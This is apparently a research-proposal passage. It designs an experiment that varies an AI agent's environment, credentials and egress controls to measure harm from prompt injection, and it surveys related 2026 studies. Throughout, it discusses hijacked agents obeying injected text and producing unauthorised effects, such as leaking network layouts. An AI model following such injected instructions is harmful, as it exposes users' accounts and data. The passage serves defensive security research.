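Incidents and red-team reports can't show how much the environment and the credentials each contribute to an agent's exposure, because the agents in them differ in too many ways. Researchers could measure this by varying the two independently while keeping the model, harness, tasks and attacks the same.

Because a laptop comes with its own credentials, the experiment needs at least three environments: a realistic laptop with saved keys and a logged-in browser, the same laptop with those credentials removed, and a fresh virtual machine on a separate network. The researchers would test each environment with copies of a user's main accounts and then with dedicated accounts, all filled with fake data. Supporters of the environment view rely heavily on egress controls, so every test should run with and without them, for a total of 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations.

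The difference between the two laptops would measure ambient authority. The difference between the stripped laptop and the virtual machine would measure what the machine contributes beyond the credentials on it. If access is what matters, the first difference should be large and the second small. If the environment matters in its own right, the second should also be large, or egress controls should prevent much of the harm even when the agent has access to the main accounts. The model's tendency to follow the injected text should barely change across the 12 combinations.

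Attack success rate alone would be too crude for comparing the harm. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) records the share of attacks with any unauthorised effect, then separately scores the worst effect of each attack from 0 to 10 and reports how many score 8 or more. Its main tests use a simulated model, but the same measures would work with a real one.

Current models may be hijacked too rarely to compare the harm. Single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5, and at that rate 1,000 attempts would produce about two hijacks. The researchers could measure how often the real model obeys the attacker, then measure harm with a stand-in that always does. The second step would require few resources, but a scripted stand-in would miss any improvising a real hijacked model might do.

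Nobody appears to have published this experiment, but several teams have varied what an agent can access. *NetInjectBench* (2026) compares different controls on agents that manage computer networks, using the same attack scenarios. Attacks aimed at sensitive information succeeded 100% of the time even when the tool that changes settings was blocked, because the agent could still read the network's layout. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) compares a single agent with a pair in which one agent reads email and only the other can send it. *Aletheia* (2026) comes close to the right method by removing one permission at a time through a sandbox's settings, but it tests whether a coding task still works, not whether an attack does.

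Other studies vary something else. Jamshidi and colleagues changed the number of agents and the attacker's strength, the systematic evaluation of OpenClaw compared six agent programs and several models, and *LivePI* used a single server. Goel tested his countermeasures one at a time, so his results can't show whether removing secrets matters more or less on an isolated machine. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise finds that most work on OpenClaw focuses on particular attacks or individual components. Researchers can already run the full experiment by copying a virtual machine, filling it with fake accounts and running the same attacks on every copy.
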